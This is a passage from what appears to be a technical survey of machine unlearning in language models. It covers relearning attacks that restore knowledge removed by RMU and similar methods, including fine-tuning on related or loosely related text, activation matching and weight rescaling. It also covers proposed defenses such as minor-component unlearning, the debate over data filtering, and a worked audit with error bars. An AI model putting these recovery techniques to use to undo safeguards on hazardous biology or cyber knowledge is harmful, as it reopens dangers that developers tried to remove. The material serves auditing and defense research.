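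They applied this procedure to RMU on Zephyr-7B and retrained the model either on multiple-choice questions or on ordinary text about the same material. The table gives the accuracy on the WMDP questions in group A.

| Method | Retrained on B, questions | Retrained on B, text | Retrained on C, questions | Retrained on C, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 41% | 48% | 43% | 50% |
| Layered RMU | 31% | 44% | 26% | 36% |

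Retraining layered RMU on questions from group C gave only 26% accuracy on group A, but training on text about group B gave 44%, close to the 48% for ordinary RMU. An auditor who ran only the first test might wrongly conclude that the knowledge in group A was gone. The protection also works mainly in one direction, since retraining on questions from group A restored accuracy on group C to 50%. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with different choices of T and V, and with both questions and ordinary text.

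### Relearning on loosely related text

Knowledge can return after unlearning even when the attacker has none of the forget set. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* in which the RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 29.9% on the biology questions. After fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Five samples of harmless text are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions.

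In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, known as benign relearning, using text that is related to the forgotten knowledge but doesn't state it. In one experiment, they made Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on questions that mention only one book by each author. The model again produced titles of the authors' other books, with a success rate of up to 40% in one comparison. A Phi-1.5 model that had never learned about the authors produced none of these titles after the same fine-tuning, so they must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

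For WMDP, Hu and colleagues picked 15 questions and had GPT-4 write general background on their subjects, then filtered out anything that gave the answers. A language model graded written answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 originally, 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and 5.2 after training on the background text. Without a never-taught model for comparison, we can't tell how much the background itself helped. In a multiple-choice version, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 47.8% with the English text and to 43.8% with German text, but it was 25.1% with gibberish.

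RMU responded differently depending on how the model had to answer.

| Zephyr-7B | Multiple-choice accuracy | Written answers (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After RMU and relearning | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| After RMU, with the scrambled layer set to zero, and relearning | 40.3% | 4.84 |

After ordinary relearning, the model chose the right option almost as often as before unlearning, but its written answers mostly repeated a single token. Hu and colleagues then set the scrambled layer's weights to zero before relearning, which removed the scrambling along with anything useful in that layer. After this relearning, the written answers recovered most of their quality. An auditor who looked only at the written answers after ordinary relearning would have missed most of the remaining knowledge.

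Hu and colleagues attribute benign relearning to associations between pieces of text. They trained Llama-2-7B on lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, unlearned the lists, and retrained the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model produced "Mark" again in every test after 17 steps. With three appearances it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did.

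In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the sentence form of the relearning data matters more than its subject. They made a model forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could give their full names. They then trained some models on other facts about the same ten authors, and others on questions asking for different authors' full names. The second kind of training brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested, none of which was RMU. When the unlearning method was 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other facts about the ten authors recovered none of the names.

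Yoon and colleagues found that most of the advantage of related texts in earlier comparisons disappeared when all texts got equal training steps and each was judged at its best point. The related texts had often received more steps because their datasets were larger. On a Harry Potter benchmark, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the books. This contrasts with Hu and colleagues' result for gibberish on WMDP, so it is unsafe to assume that unrelated text is always harmless.

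Yoon and colleagues also propose paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning as a defense, and this suppresses benign relearning in their experiments. An auditor of such a model can no longer count on retraining with one sentence form to bring back the rest of the forgotten material, so the auditor should vary the form of the retraining text.

### Hiding knowledge in minor components

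*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) explains in geometric terms why retraining on some facts recovers others. The researchers recorded Llama-3.1-8B's MLP outputs on the forget set and computed their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones make up the rest.

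Xiao and colleagues then tracked each component through unlearning and relearning. Unlearning moved the activations mostly along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Changes along minor components were smaller, but relearning reversed less of them. The pattern was similar for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and the other methods they tried.

Dominant components tend to represent features that many texts share, such as subject and style. Training examples therefore push the weights in similar directions along these components, and their effects add up. Since T and V share these features, a correction learned on T also applies to V. RMU is an extreme case because it moves every forget-set text toward the same vector, so one correction works for all of them. Minor components represent details of individual texts, so the corrections for different texts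 point in different directions and largely cancel. Restoring a detail for one fact also does little to help recover another.

Xiao and colleagues also derive a formula, assuming that small changes to the weights have proportional effects on the activations. After n steps of relearning, the share of the change reversed along component k is about

1 − exp(−a · σ_k² · n)

where σ_k² is the variance along the component and a is a positive constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant component, it has reversed only 3% along the minor one, which would need 100 times as many steps to catch up.

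The derivation also assumes that the unlearning target is small compared with the variation in the activations. This assumption fits RMU poorly, because RMU typically works by making activations much longer. The evidence for the pattern in RMU therefore comes from the measurements rather than the derivation.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) directs the changes toward the minor components. Before unlearning, it computes the average activation on the forget set and the leading principal components. It then removes these directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so changes along them no longer reduce the loss. The main experiments removed 32 directions for cybersecurity and 8 for biology.

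MCU can modify RMU or MLP Breaking, a method that makes the MLP outputs on forget-set text perpendicular to the original ones. MCU also works with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which filters common directions out of the weight updates. Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test with 80% of the facts in T. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

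| Method | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | Biology, before | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

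MCU alone barely helps RMU. It helps more clearly when combined with CIR, and the best combination also kept MMLU accuracy within one percentage point of the original model's 65.1%. However, MCU did not have the lowest cybersecurity score after retraining. MLP Breaking scored 28.5% when combined with CIR and sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks weights whose loss stays low under small changes.

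Some of these methods started from different accuracies, so Xiao and colleagues also compared versions that had forgotten equally well before retraining. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR then lowered the final accuracy from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. The full sets had 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions, so V had about 41 and 29, and the differences amount to between one and three questions. MCU also reduced the accuracy regained on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, so chance is a less likely explanation.

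In the second test, the attacker has both the original and unlearned models, and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's MLP activations on T. This brought the accuracy of a model unlearned by gradient ascent back to 58.6% on cybersecurity and 64.7% on biology, slightly above the original model's accuracy. With MLP Breaking and CIR, accuracy reached 35.8% on cybersecurity and 31.8% on biology. Adding MCU kept it to 28.7% and 28.0%.

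Xiao and colleagues describe this attack as a strictly stronger threat, but on cybersecurity it recovered less from the MCU model than ordinary retraining did, possibly because it minimizes squared distance. Changes along minor components are usually small in absolute size, so a slight mismatch along a dominant component can outweigh them. An attacker who knew about MCU could divide the error along each component by its usual variance, which would give the minor components equal weight.

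## Why zero measured information does not guarantee slow relearning

A developer who plans to release a model's weights wants to know how much training an attacker would need to restore what unlearning removed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that having no information left about a subject does not guarantee that a model will be slow to retrain on it. Their smallest example has zero information and recovers completely in one training step.

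### Recovery time

Recovery time is the number of updates that a stated fine-tuning procedure needs to bring a model's loss on the attacker's data down to a chosen threshold ε:

τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε

Here θ_t are the weights after t updates, L is the average loss on the attacker's data, and E averages over the random choices in training. If the loss never gets that low, τ is infinite. The procedure includes the optimizer, the step size and the choice of weights to train, and changing any of these can change τ.

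Unlike Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, recovery time depends on data that contains the answers, so a short recovery time may mean only that the model learns fast.

A guarantee based on information would be a formula B that converts the measured information I into a lower bound on τ, the number of updates an attack needs, with B(I) ≤ τ for every model and attack it covers. Any attack that starts above the threshold needs at least one update, so a lower bound of one adds nothing.

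### A model that relearns in one step

Suppose the input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer Y equals X. The model multiplies its input by a single weight a, so its output is Z = a·X. If the developer releases it with a = 0, the output is 0 for both inputs, so I(Y;Z) = 0.

The attacker fine-tunes the model with squared loss. Because X² = 1, the loss is the same for every example:

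L(a) = ½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)²

Its derivative is a − 1, which is −1 at the released weight. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 gives

a = 0 − 1 · (−1) = 1

The model now answers correctly for both inputs, so any formula B that covers this model and attack can give a minimum of no more than one update when the information is zero.

The weight a = 0 carries no information about the rule either. The developer could release it whether the right answer was X or −X, so the weight wouldn't reveal which was right. An attacker can supply that one missing bit with a single labeled example, and the model needs only one step to learn it because its input already contains everything else.

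Rosati and colleagues extend the example to data filtering, in which the developer removes harmful text before training. They add a second weight for a harmless task and train only that weight, on harmless data. The harmful examples never influence the model, yet its recovery time is still one.

Relearning speed depends on the attack as well as the model. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the attacker needs 22 steps to reduce the loss to 1% of its starting value.

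### A layer trained to a constant target

A second construction is closer to RMU. Let φ(x) be the features that a layer receives from the layers before it, which stay frozen. The layer computes

z = Wφ(x) + b

and unlearning trains W and b to bring z as close as possible to a constant vector u. The loss is zero at W = 0 and b = u. Every text then produces exactly u, so no probe of any size can read anything from z.

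Gradient descent uses the derivatives of z. The i-th output has derivative φ_j(x) with respect to W_ij and 1 with respect to b_i, and the other outputs have derivative zero with respect to both. None of these values depends on W or b, so they are the same as before unlearning. The layer can therefore learn from the features as easily as before, even though its activations are now useless to a reader.

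Rosati and colleagues also derive an upper limit on recovery time from these derivatives. For squared loss, the limit depends on K, the matrix of inner products between the derivatives of the outputs on all the attacker's examples. If the step size η is small enough for training to be stable, each step of gradient descent multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The initial information doesn't appear in this formula. With ηλ = 0.1, the loss falls at least a hundredfold within 44 steps.

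Unlike this construction, RMU has a retain term, so it can't set W to zero for all texts. It also edits several nonlinear layers, whose derivatives do depend on their weights, and real training stops short of the target. But RMU also leaves the layers before the edited ones unchanged, so anyone who retrains the rest still has the original features.

Removing information can also leave a model that doesn't relearn at all. Suppose a model with weights a and b outputs a·b·X. The releases (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both have zero information and minimize the same unlearning loss. From (0, 1), one step of size 1 reaches (1, 1) and recovers the rule. From (0, 0), gradient descent never moves because both derivatives are zero. This protection is fragile, because an attacker who first changes both weights to 0.01 can bring a·b to 0.96 in seven steps of size 1.

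### Rescaled copies of the same model

The attention part of a transformer multiplies each activation by two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, to produce vectors called queries and keys. It uses these vectors only through their inner products. Multiplying W_Q (and any bias added to it) by α and dividing W_K by α leaves every inner product unchanged. Apart from rounding, the activations passed between layers and the model's answers also stay the same, so any measurement of information in those activations gives the same result for the original and rescaled models.

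Training affects the two copies differently, as the two-weight model shows. Suppose a = 0 and the attacker trains only a, with a step size of 0.01. Each step removes a fraction 0.01·b² of the error. With b = 1, that is 1% per step, so halving the error takes 69 steps. With b = 10, the output still starts at zero, but the first step removes all of the error.

Some models compute the same function after one block of weights is multiplied by α and another is divided by α. Plain gradient descent on the rescaled weights then behaves as if the first block's step size had been divided by α² and the second block's multiplied by α². With α = 8, the query weights learn 64 times more slowly and the key weights 64 times faster. An optimizer such as Adam, whose steps have roughly the same size regardless of gradient scale, changes these factors but doesn't remove the effect.

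Rescaled copies of a model all have the same information, so a formula based on information must give them all the same minimum recovery time. That minimum can't exceed the recovery time of the fastest copy. Rosati and colleagues point out that it could still be useful if every copy were slow, but their one-step example rules this out for a formula meant to cover all models.

One test of rescaling used Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Six copies with identical outputs learned the same 128 random pairings of items and answers, in the same order. They took between 865 and 1,825 steps to reach the same loss.

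A test on a larger model, Pythia-160M, left exactly zero information at one layer. The researchers froze the model and trained a small network on top of it to sort news articles into four categories. They then set one of that network's matrices to zero, which made its output the same for every article. Retraining only that matrix took a median of one update to reach 70% accuracy. When they scaled the matrix feeding into it down to 2% of its original magnitude, the median rose to 306 updates, and at 1.5% no run reached 70% within 500 updates. An attacker can cancel this slowdown exactly by dividing the learning rate by the square of the scale factor.

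In the small network, only the activation at the zeroed matrix had zero information. The weights on either side still held much of what they had learned from the news task, as RMU's unedited layers do.

### Full information without fast relearning

Information can also be present without making relearning faster. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model that consists of one number, θ, which starts at 0 and is also the model's prediction. The model trains once on a secret label Y, which is +1 or −1, and then on harmless examples labeled 0. Each harmless example shrinks θ without changing its sign, so anyone who reads θ exactly can recover Y.

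With a step size of 0.1, the secret example moves θ to 0.1·Y. After 50 harmless examples, θ is about 0.0005·Y. It still carries the full bit, but the model's prediction is almost zero. An attacker who now trains on the secret example with the same step size needs 8 steps to bring the loss down to 0.1, as many as for a model that never saw the secret. If the secret example had come last in training, the attacker would have needed 7 steps.

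Experiments on Pythia-160M fit this pattern. The researchers kept the amount of training on a target task the same but moved it to different points in a longer training run. Recovery time tended to fall as the target task came later.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between probes and relearning. It measures how long networks took to relearn certain rules of a grammar after being fine-tuned to stop using them. Relearning time began to rise while linear probes could still read the relevant structure almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had made the rules less and less probable, and reversing this took extra steps even before the representations had changed much.

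### Unlearning in a small BERT model

Rosati and colleagues also ran an unlearning experiment on BERT-Tiny, a two-layer language model. They trained it to classify news articles by topic, then made it forget the difference between world news and business news. For each world or business article, unlearning pushed the activations at the input embeddings and after each layer toward those of a randomly drawn sports or technology article. Meanwhile, ordinary training continued on sports and technology articles. Unlike RMU, which uses one fixed target vector, this method drew new targets at every update.

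Usable information was measured with a linear classifier for telling world news from business news. Recovery meant at least 75% accuracy and a loss of at most 0.5 nats on these two topics.

| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten topics | Usable information at the last layer | Updates to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 91.7% | 0.457 nats | 0 |
| After unlearning | 53.4% | 0.115 nats | 252 |
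| Pretrained, never taught the news task | about 50% | not reported | 75 |
| Random initialization | 50.0% | 0.140 nats | over 1,000 |

After unlearning, the model's last layer had less usable information than a random network's, but the model recovered at least four times as fast as the random network. An auditor who compared both measurements with the random network's would conclude from the probe that no information remained, but would conclude from the recovery time that a great deal remained.

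The never-taught model makes the second conclusion doubtful. It learned the topics in 75 updates, so general language skills from pretraining are enough for fast learning. The unlearned model took 252 updates, which doesn't show that it kept anything about the forgotten topics, and unlearning may even have slowed it down. The comparison is imperfect because the never-taught model scored only 34.1% on sports and technology, while the unlearned model scored 96.3%. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) addresses the same problem for image classifiers by subtracting the score of a matched model that never saw the forgotten class.

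The information result is also limited, because the unlearned model had less measured information than the random network only at the last layer. It had 0.178 nats at the embeddings, versus 0.140 for the random network, and 0.150 after the first layer, versus 0.139. A stronger probe might have found more information at any of these points.

The researchers then rescaled the query and key weights of one unlearned model with α = 32. Its outputs didn't change, but its recovery time fell from 280 updates to 25. Because the two copies have the same activations, a difference in information can't explain the gap.

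This comparison used one random seed and only three learning rates. Both copies recovered fastest at the highest rate. An even higher rate might have sped up the original copy, so part of the elevenfold difference may reflect the narrow range of rates.

### The dispute over filtered training data

If unlearning can't reliably remove knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong post, argues that apart from badly damaging the model, "what actually works is never learning in the first place."

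The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology. Their strong filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, whereas earlier defenses had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

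Rosati and colleagues attacked the same models differently, by fine-tuning all the weights on 1,173 WMDP biology questions for 293 updates. They then tested the models on another 100 questions. They ran the attack on both models as released and on one rescaled copy of each, with three random orders of the training questions.

| Model | α | Median updates to 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Final test accuracy |
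|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the filtered model removed its disadvantage in training accuracy. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. A gap in recovery time between two released models is therefore weak evidence that they differ in what they know.

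Rosati and colleagues go further and call the original tamper-resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights were scaled. Their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. It used a few hundred updates on exam questions, so it didn't repeat the long attack on scientific text. They also never tried a rescaling that would speed up the unfiltered model's learning, though by their own argument a fair comparison would use the fastest-learning copy of each model. Even without rescaling, the unfiltered model finished six points ahead of the rescaled filtered model on the test questions.

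Another weakness is that models can answer some of the questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology, slightly more than the filtered model scored after the attack without rescaling. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, scored 54.7% when it saw only the options, about the same as the rescaled filtered model. Fine-tuning on exam questions can teach a model such shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built a subset that excludes the 405 questions that three models all answered correctly from the options alone, but the reanalysis used all 1,273 questions.

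As of early December 2026, O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

Other experiments suggest that filtering does slow relearning, by an amount that depends heavily on the attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports how many steps models needed to reach 60% on WMDP biology at different learning rates. At the highest rate, 0.00003, the filtered model took 126 steps and an RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B took 23. At 0.00001, the filtered model had not reached 60% after 510 steps. The RMU model looked equally resistant at 0.000001, but took only 40 steps at 0.000005. The two methods started from different base models, so the step counts don't isolate the effect of filtering.

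In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made a more controlled comparison, using medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on filtered data and measured how much medical text each needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on other medical papers. They gave the attacker the fastest learning rate and schedule they found for each model. The largest filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, and applying RMU to it raised this to only 0.15 million.

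Their own method, DETER, interrupts training on the filtered data at regular intervals with a step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining, 14 times as many as RMU. Before the attack, however, the RMU model did worse on medical questions, with a loss on the correct answers 4.7 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 4.1 for DETER. A model's performance at release is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to retrain. DETER's advantage might be smaller against an attacker who also tried rescaling the weights.

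The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering selectively removed the targeted abilities from models trained on protein data, but that the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

### What zero information still guarantees

Rosati and colleagues argue only that the absence of information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. They accept that unlearning and filtering can slow an attack, for example by raising the initial loss or by changing the derivatives used in training. Their result is therefore compatible with the results on MUSE, where lower probe leakage accompanied better resistance to relearning. They also say that limits on what a model reveals at inference, without further training, still hold.

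Zero information in the weights gives a further guarantee, which recovery time doesn't measure. Suppose the weights θ carry no information about a whole set of facts taken together, and the facts are independent of one another. An attacker retrains the model on some of them, T, and tests it on the rest, V. Then

I(V; θ, T) = I(V;T) + I(V;θ|T) = 0

The first term is zero because the facts are independent, and the second is zero because the weights contain no information about T and V jointly. The retrained model is computed from θ and T, so by the data processing inequality it can do no better than guess V.

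The information has to be measured about the answers taken together. A weight that records only whether two yes-or-no answers agree carries no information about either answer alone, but anyone who knows one answer can use it to work out the other.

An attacker facing such a model has to supply every fact. One example is enough to teach a simple rule like Y = X, but collecting data on thousands of unrelated facts may be harder than training on it. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about hazardous biology, noting that the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. They add that nobody yet knows how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

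### What a guarantee of slow relearning would have to limit

The derivatives give an upper limit on recovery time, which shows when an attack must be fast. But a developer needs a limit on how much progress any permitted attack can make. Suppose the gradient's length is at most G everywhere the attacker can reach. An update with step size η then moves the weights by at most ηG, so it lowers the loss by at most ηG². If G = 1 and η = 0.01, lowering the loss by 1 takes at least 100 steps.

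Both numbers are hard to enforce. The attacker chooses the step size, and can often make gradients longer by rescaling weights. A tenfold longer gradient reduces the minimum from 100 steps to one. Measuring the derivatives at release isn't enough to establish the limit on G, because they change as the model trains and the limit has to hold at every point the attack could pass through.

Some defenses slow training by rescaling weights. In their earlier paper, Rosati and colleagues greatly enlarged parts of a few weight matrices and added layers that canceled the effect on the model's answers. When the enlargement factor was large enough, training broke down at every learning rate they tried. But they also proved that an attacker can undo such defenses by splitting each layer into several. Replacing every layer with four can reduce a factor of 10,000 to 10, since 10⁴ = 10,000, but it makes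 the model about four times as large.

A developer can also optimize directly for slow relearning. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose relearning delay as a measure of unlearning in image models. As with a probe used in training, slow relearning under the procedure the developer optimized against is weak evidence of slow relearning under other procedures.

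Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, define the goal as a worst-case requirement. The model's performance on the removed capability must stay below a set level for every attack within a given budget and every question format, while its other abilities remain intact. They note that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch.

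In tests, narrow RMU edits to Qwen3-8B removed much of the model's ability to program in Perl without much harm to its other skills. Training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost Perl ability in each of the five edited models.

The definition also specifies the number format of the weights, because rounding can hide a successful attack. At the lowest learning rate, training on eight examples restored some of the model's Perl ability in 32-bit arithmetic, but 82% of the gain disappeared when the researchers tested the model in 16-bit arithmetic. At learning rates at least ten times higher, almost all of the gain remained in 16-bit arithmetic in the runs where recovery was large enough to measure reliably.

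## An audit worked through with numbers

The case below and its scores are invented. A developer trains a language model on a large body of text that includes 600 facts about a hazardous subject, then uses RMU to scramble the model's representations of that subject. The developer also trains a reference model on the same text without the 600 facts, which few real developers could afford.

An auditor writes one question per fact, with four options in random order, and checks that no fact helps anyone guess another. The auditor then divides the facts at random into five groups of 120.

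For the probes, the auditor trains on four groups and tests on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test group once. Retraining takes more compute, so the auditor does it for only one split, training on four groups (480 facts) and testing on the remaining 120 facts. Each retraining score is the average of five runs with different random seeds. The auditor chooses all settings, such as the layer and the learning rate, using only the training groups.

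| Measurement | Accuracy | Test questions | Standard error | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, scrambled model | 27% | 600 | 1.8 points | 0.00 bits |
| Stronger probe, scrambled model | 41% | 600 | 2.0 points | 0.09 bits |
| Stronger probe, reference model | 31% | 600 | 1.9 points | 0.01 bits |
| Scrambled model after retraining | 58% | 120 | 4.5 points | 0.35 bits |
| Original model after retraining | 62% | 120 | 4.4 points | 0.44 bits |
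| Reference model after retraining | 31% | 120 | 4.2 points | 0.01 bits |

### The standard errors

For right-or-wrong scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is √(0.41 · 0.59/600), or 2.0 points, for the stronger probe and √(0.58 · 0.42/120), or 4.5 points, for the retrained scrambled model. The five seeds in the retraining test also produced 600 answers, but to the same 120 questions, and Miller warns against counting repeated answers to one question as independent. Using n = 600 for that test would understate the standard error by more than half.

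A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, but on small tests this rule makes the interval too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that in simulations with 100 questions, such intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, an older formula that most statistics software includes. For 58% on 120 questions, it gives 49.1% to 66.4%, against 49.2% to 66.8% from the usual rule. The choice hardly matters here, but it matters more with 20 questions or with scores near 0% or 100%.

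The formula also holds only if the questions are independent. Suppose the 600 questions covered 30 people, with 20 questions each, and a model always got either all or none of a person's questions right. The 600 questions would then be worth only 30 independent ones, and the stronger probe's standard error would be 9 points. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error.

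### What the probes found

The linear probe's 27% is about one standard error above guessing, so it is no evidence that the activations contain the answers. The stronger probe, which combines the activations of all tokens, reaches 41%. That is 16 points above guessing, but the reference model gets 6 of those points without having seen the facts, presumably because some wrong options are easy to rule out. The other 10 points are the evidence of remaining knowledge.

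If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.0² + 1.9²), or 2.8 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 5 to 15 points. But both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. Comparing them question by question removes that shared variation and normally narrows the interval.

Fano's inequality converts the accuracy to a minimum in bits. The error rate is 0.59, so the activations carry at least

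2 − h(0.59) − 0.59 · log₂ 3 = 2 − 0.977 − 0.935 = 0.09 bits

about the right option. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) works out when this minimum is exact: the probe has to be equally reliable whichever option it picks, and its errors have to be spread evenly over the other three. Any other pattern means more information. If each wrong pick left only two of the other options possible, and those two were equally likely, the same 41% would imply 0.43 bits.

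### What retraining brought back

After retraining, the scrambled model answers 58% of the held-out questions, so its answers carry at least 0.35 bits about the right option. The recovery rate is 58/62, or 94%. Subtracting the reference model's score from both numbers gives

(58 − 31)/(62 − 31) = 27/31 = 87%

The second rate leaves out what a model could get by guessing or elimination, so it is the better estimate of how much of the original's knowledge came back. It is not precise. If the scrambled and original models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the 95% interval runs from roughly 60% to 114%. (A value above 100% would mean that the scrambled model did better than the original.)

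The reference model was never damaged and had the same retraining, yet it scored only 31%. Retraining may have repaired the scrambled model enough for it to eliminate bad options, but repair alone should not take it much beyond that score. The remaining 27 points (95% interval 15 to 39) are best explained by facts that were still in the weights.

This scramble mostly hid the facts. The test can't show that the scramble removed any of them, because the 4-point gap between the scrambled and original models is well within the margin of error.

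### Why the figures differ, and why their bits don't add up

The low probe scores and the high relearning score are compatible because retraining can use more of the model than either probe can. The linear probe can use only what lies along fixed directions in one activation. The stronger probe can combine tokens and undo simple distortions, but it is still limited to what the scrambled model computes from the question. Retraining can also recover facts that are in the weights but never reach the scrambled activations.

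Adding the 0.09 bits from the stronger probe to the 0.35 bits from retraining could count the same information twice, because both tests measure information about the same answers. If the probe succeeds only on facts that retraining also recovers, its result may add nothing. The total, 0.44 bits, happens to equal the original model's figure after retraining, but that match does not show that the audit found all the information in the original model.

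Subtracting the reference model's bits from the scrambled model's is also unreliable. The stronger probe's 0.09 bits on the scrambled model and 0.01 on the reference are both lower bounds, so subtracting them does not give a lower bound on the difference. The two models' activations may also help answer different questions. *Conditional probing* handles this by comparing a probe trained on a baseline alone with one trained on the baseline plus the activations under study. For parts of speech in the second layer of ELMo, with plain word vectors as the baseline, subtraction gave 0.16 bits and conditional probing gave 0.20. In the invented audit, the baseline would be the reference model's activations.

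The auditor also should not divide bits to get a recovery rate. Here 0.35/0.44 is 80%, which differs from the other two figures, 94% and 87%, only because bits and accuracy are different scales.

### If retraining had yielded 33%

Suppose everything else stays the same, but the scrambled model reaches only 33% after retraining. The plain recovery rate is 33/62, or 53%, which looks as if half the knowledge had returned. Subtracting the reference model's score from both numbers gives 2/31, or 6%, so reporting only the plain rate would be badly misleading.

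The auditor can report that this retraining left the scrambled model far short of the original, by 29 points (95% interval 17 to 41). The auditor can also report that the test detected no advantage for the scrambled model over the reference model.

Failing to detect an advantage does not show that there is none. The difference of 2 points has a 95% interval from −10 to 14, and 14 points would be nearly half of the original's lead over the reference. To claim that two models are practically equal, the auditor has to choose in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits before testing and compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where there is none.

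Suppose the limit is 10 points. The usual equivalence test requires the whole 90% interval to lie between −10 and 10. With 120 questions, the interval runs from −8 to 12, so the claim fails. If the auditor rotated the groups and got the same accuracies on all 600 facts, the interval would shrink to about −2 to 6, and the claim would pass. Collecting more answers per question can also narrow the interval. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on a coding test with 164 questions, averaging over repeated answers cut the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to 1 or 2.

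Even then, the claim covers only the retraining that the auditor tried. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested an unlearning method that generally slowed relearning, but accuracy still rose substantially with more training, which the paper calls "delayed rather than prevented recovery". The learning rate matters too. In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,020 biology questions and tested them on 255 others. Once they had tried enough learning rates, none of the unlearning methods prevented recovery.

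A scrambled model can also match the reference model's score at one moment but learn differently. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment that trained a previously capable model to behave like one never exposed to the capability. The previously capable model still recovered faster. The auditor should therefore compare the scrambled and reference models throughout retraining.

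In this version of the case, the stronger probe still scores 10 points higher on the scrambled model than on the reference, which gives the auditor another reason not to say that the facts are gone. Either some of the facts remain and this retraining failed to expose them, or the scrambled model represents questions in a way that makes it easier for the probe to eliminate wrong answers. The auditor can't distinguish between these explanations by shuffling the answers. Scrambling a second reference model in the same way could help, because that model would have the same distortion without the facts.

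### Reading the two tests together

In the table, "above" means above the reference model by more than the margin of error, and "level" means the auditor found no such difference.

| Probe | Held-out facts after retraining | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above | Above | The facts are still in the model, and the activations already reveal something about the answers. |
| Level | Above | The facts are still in the weights, but this probe can't find them in the activations. |
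| Above | Level | Some information about the answers probably remains, but this retraining didn't make the model use it. Check that the reference is a fair match. |
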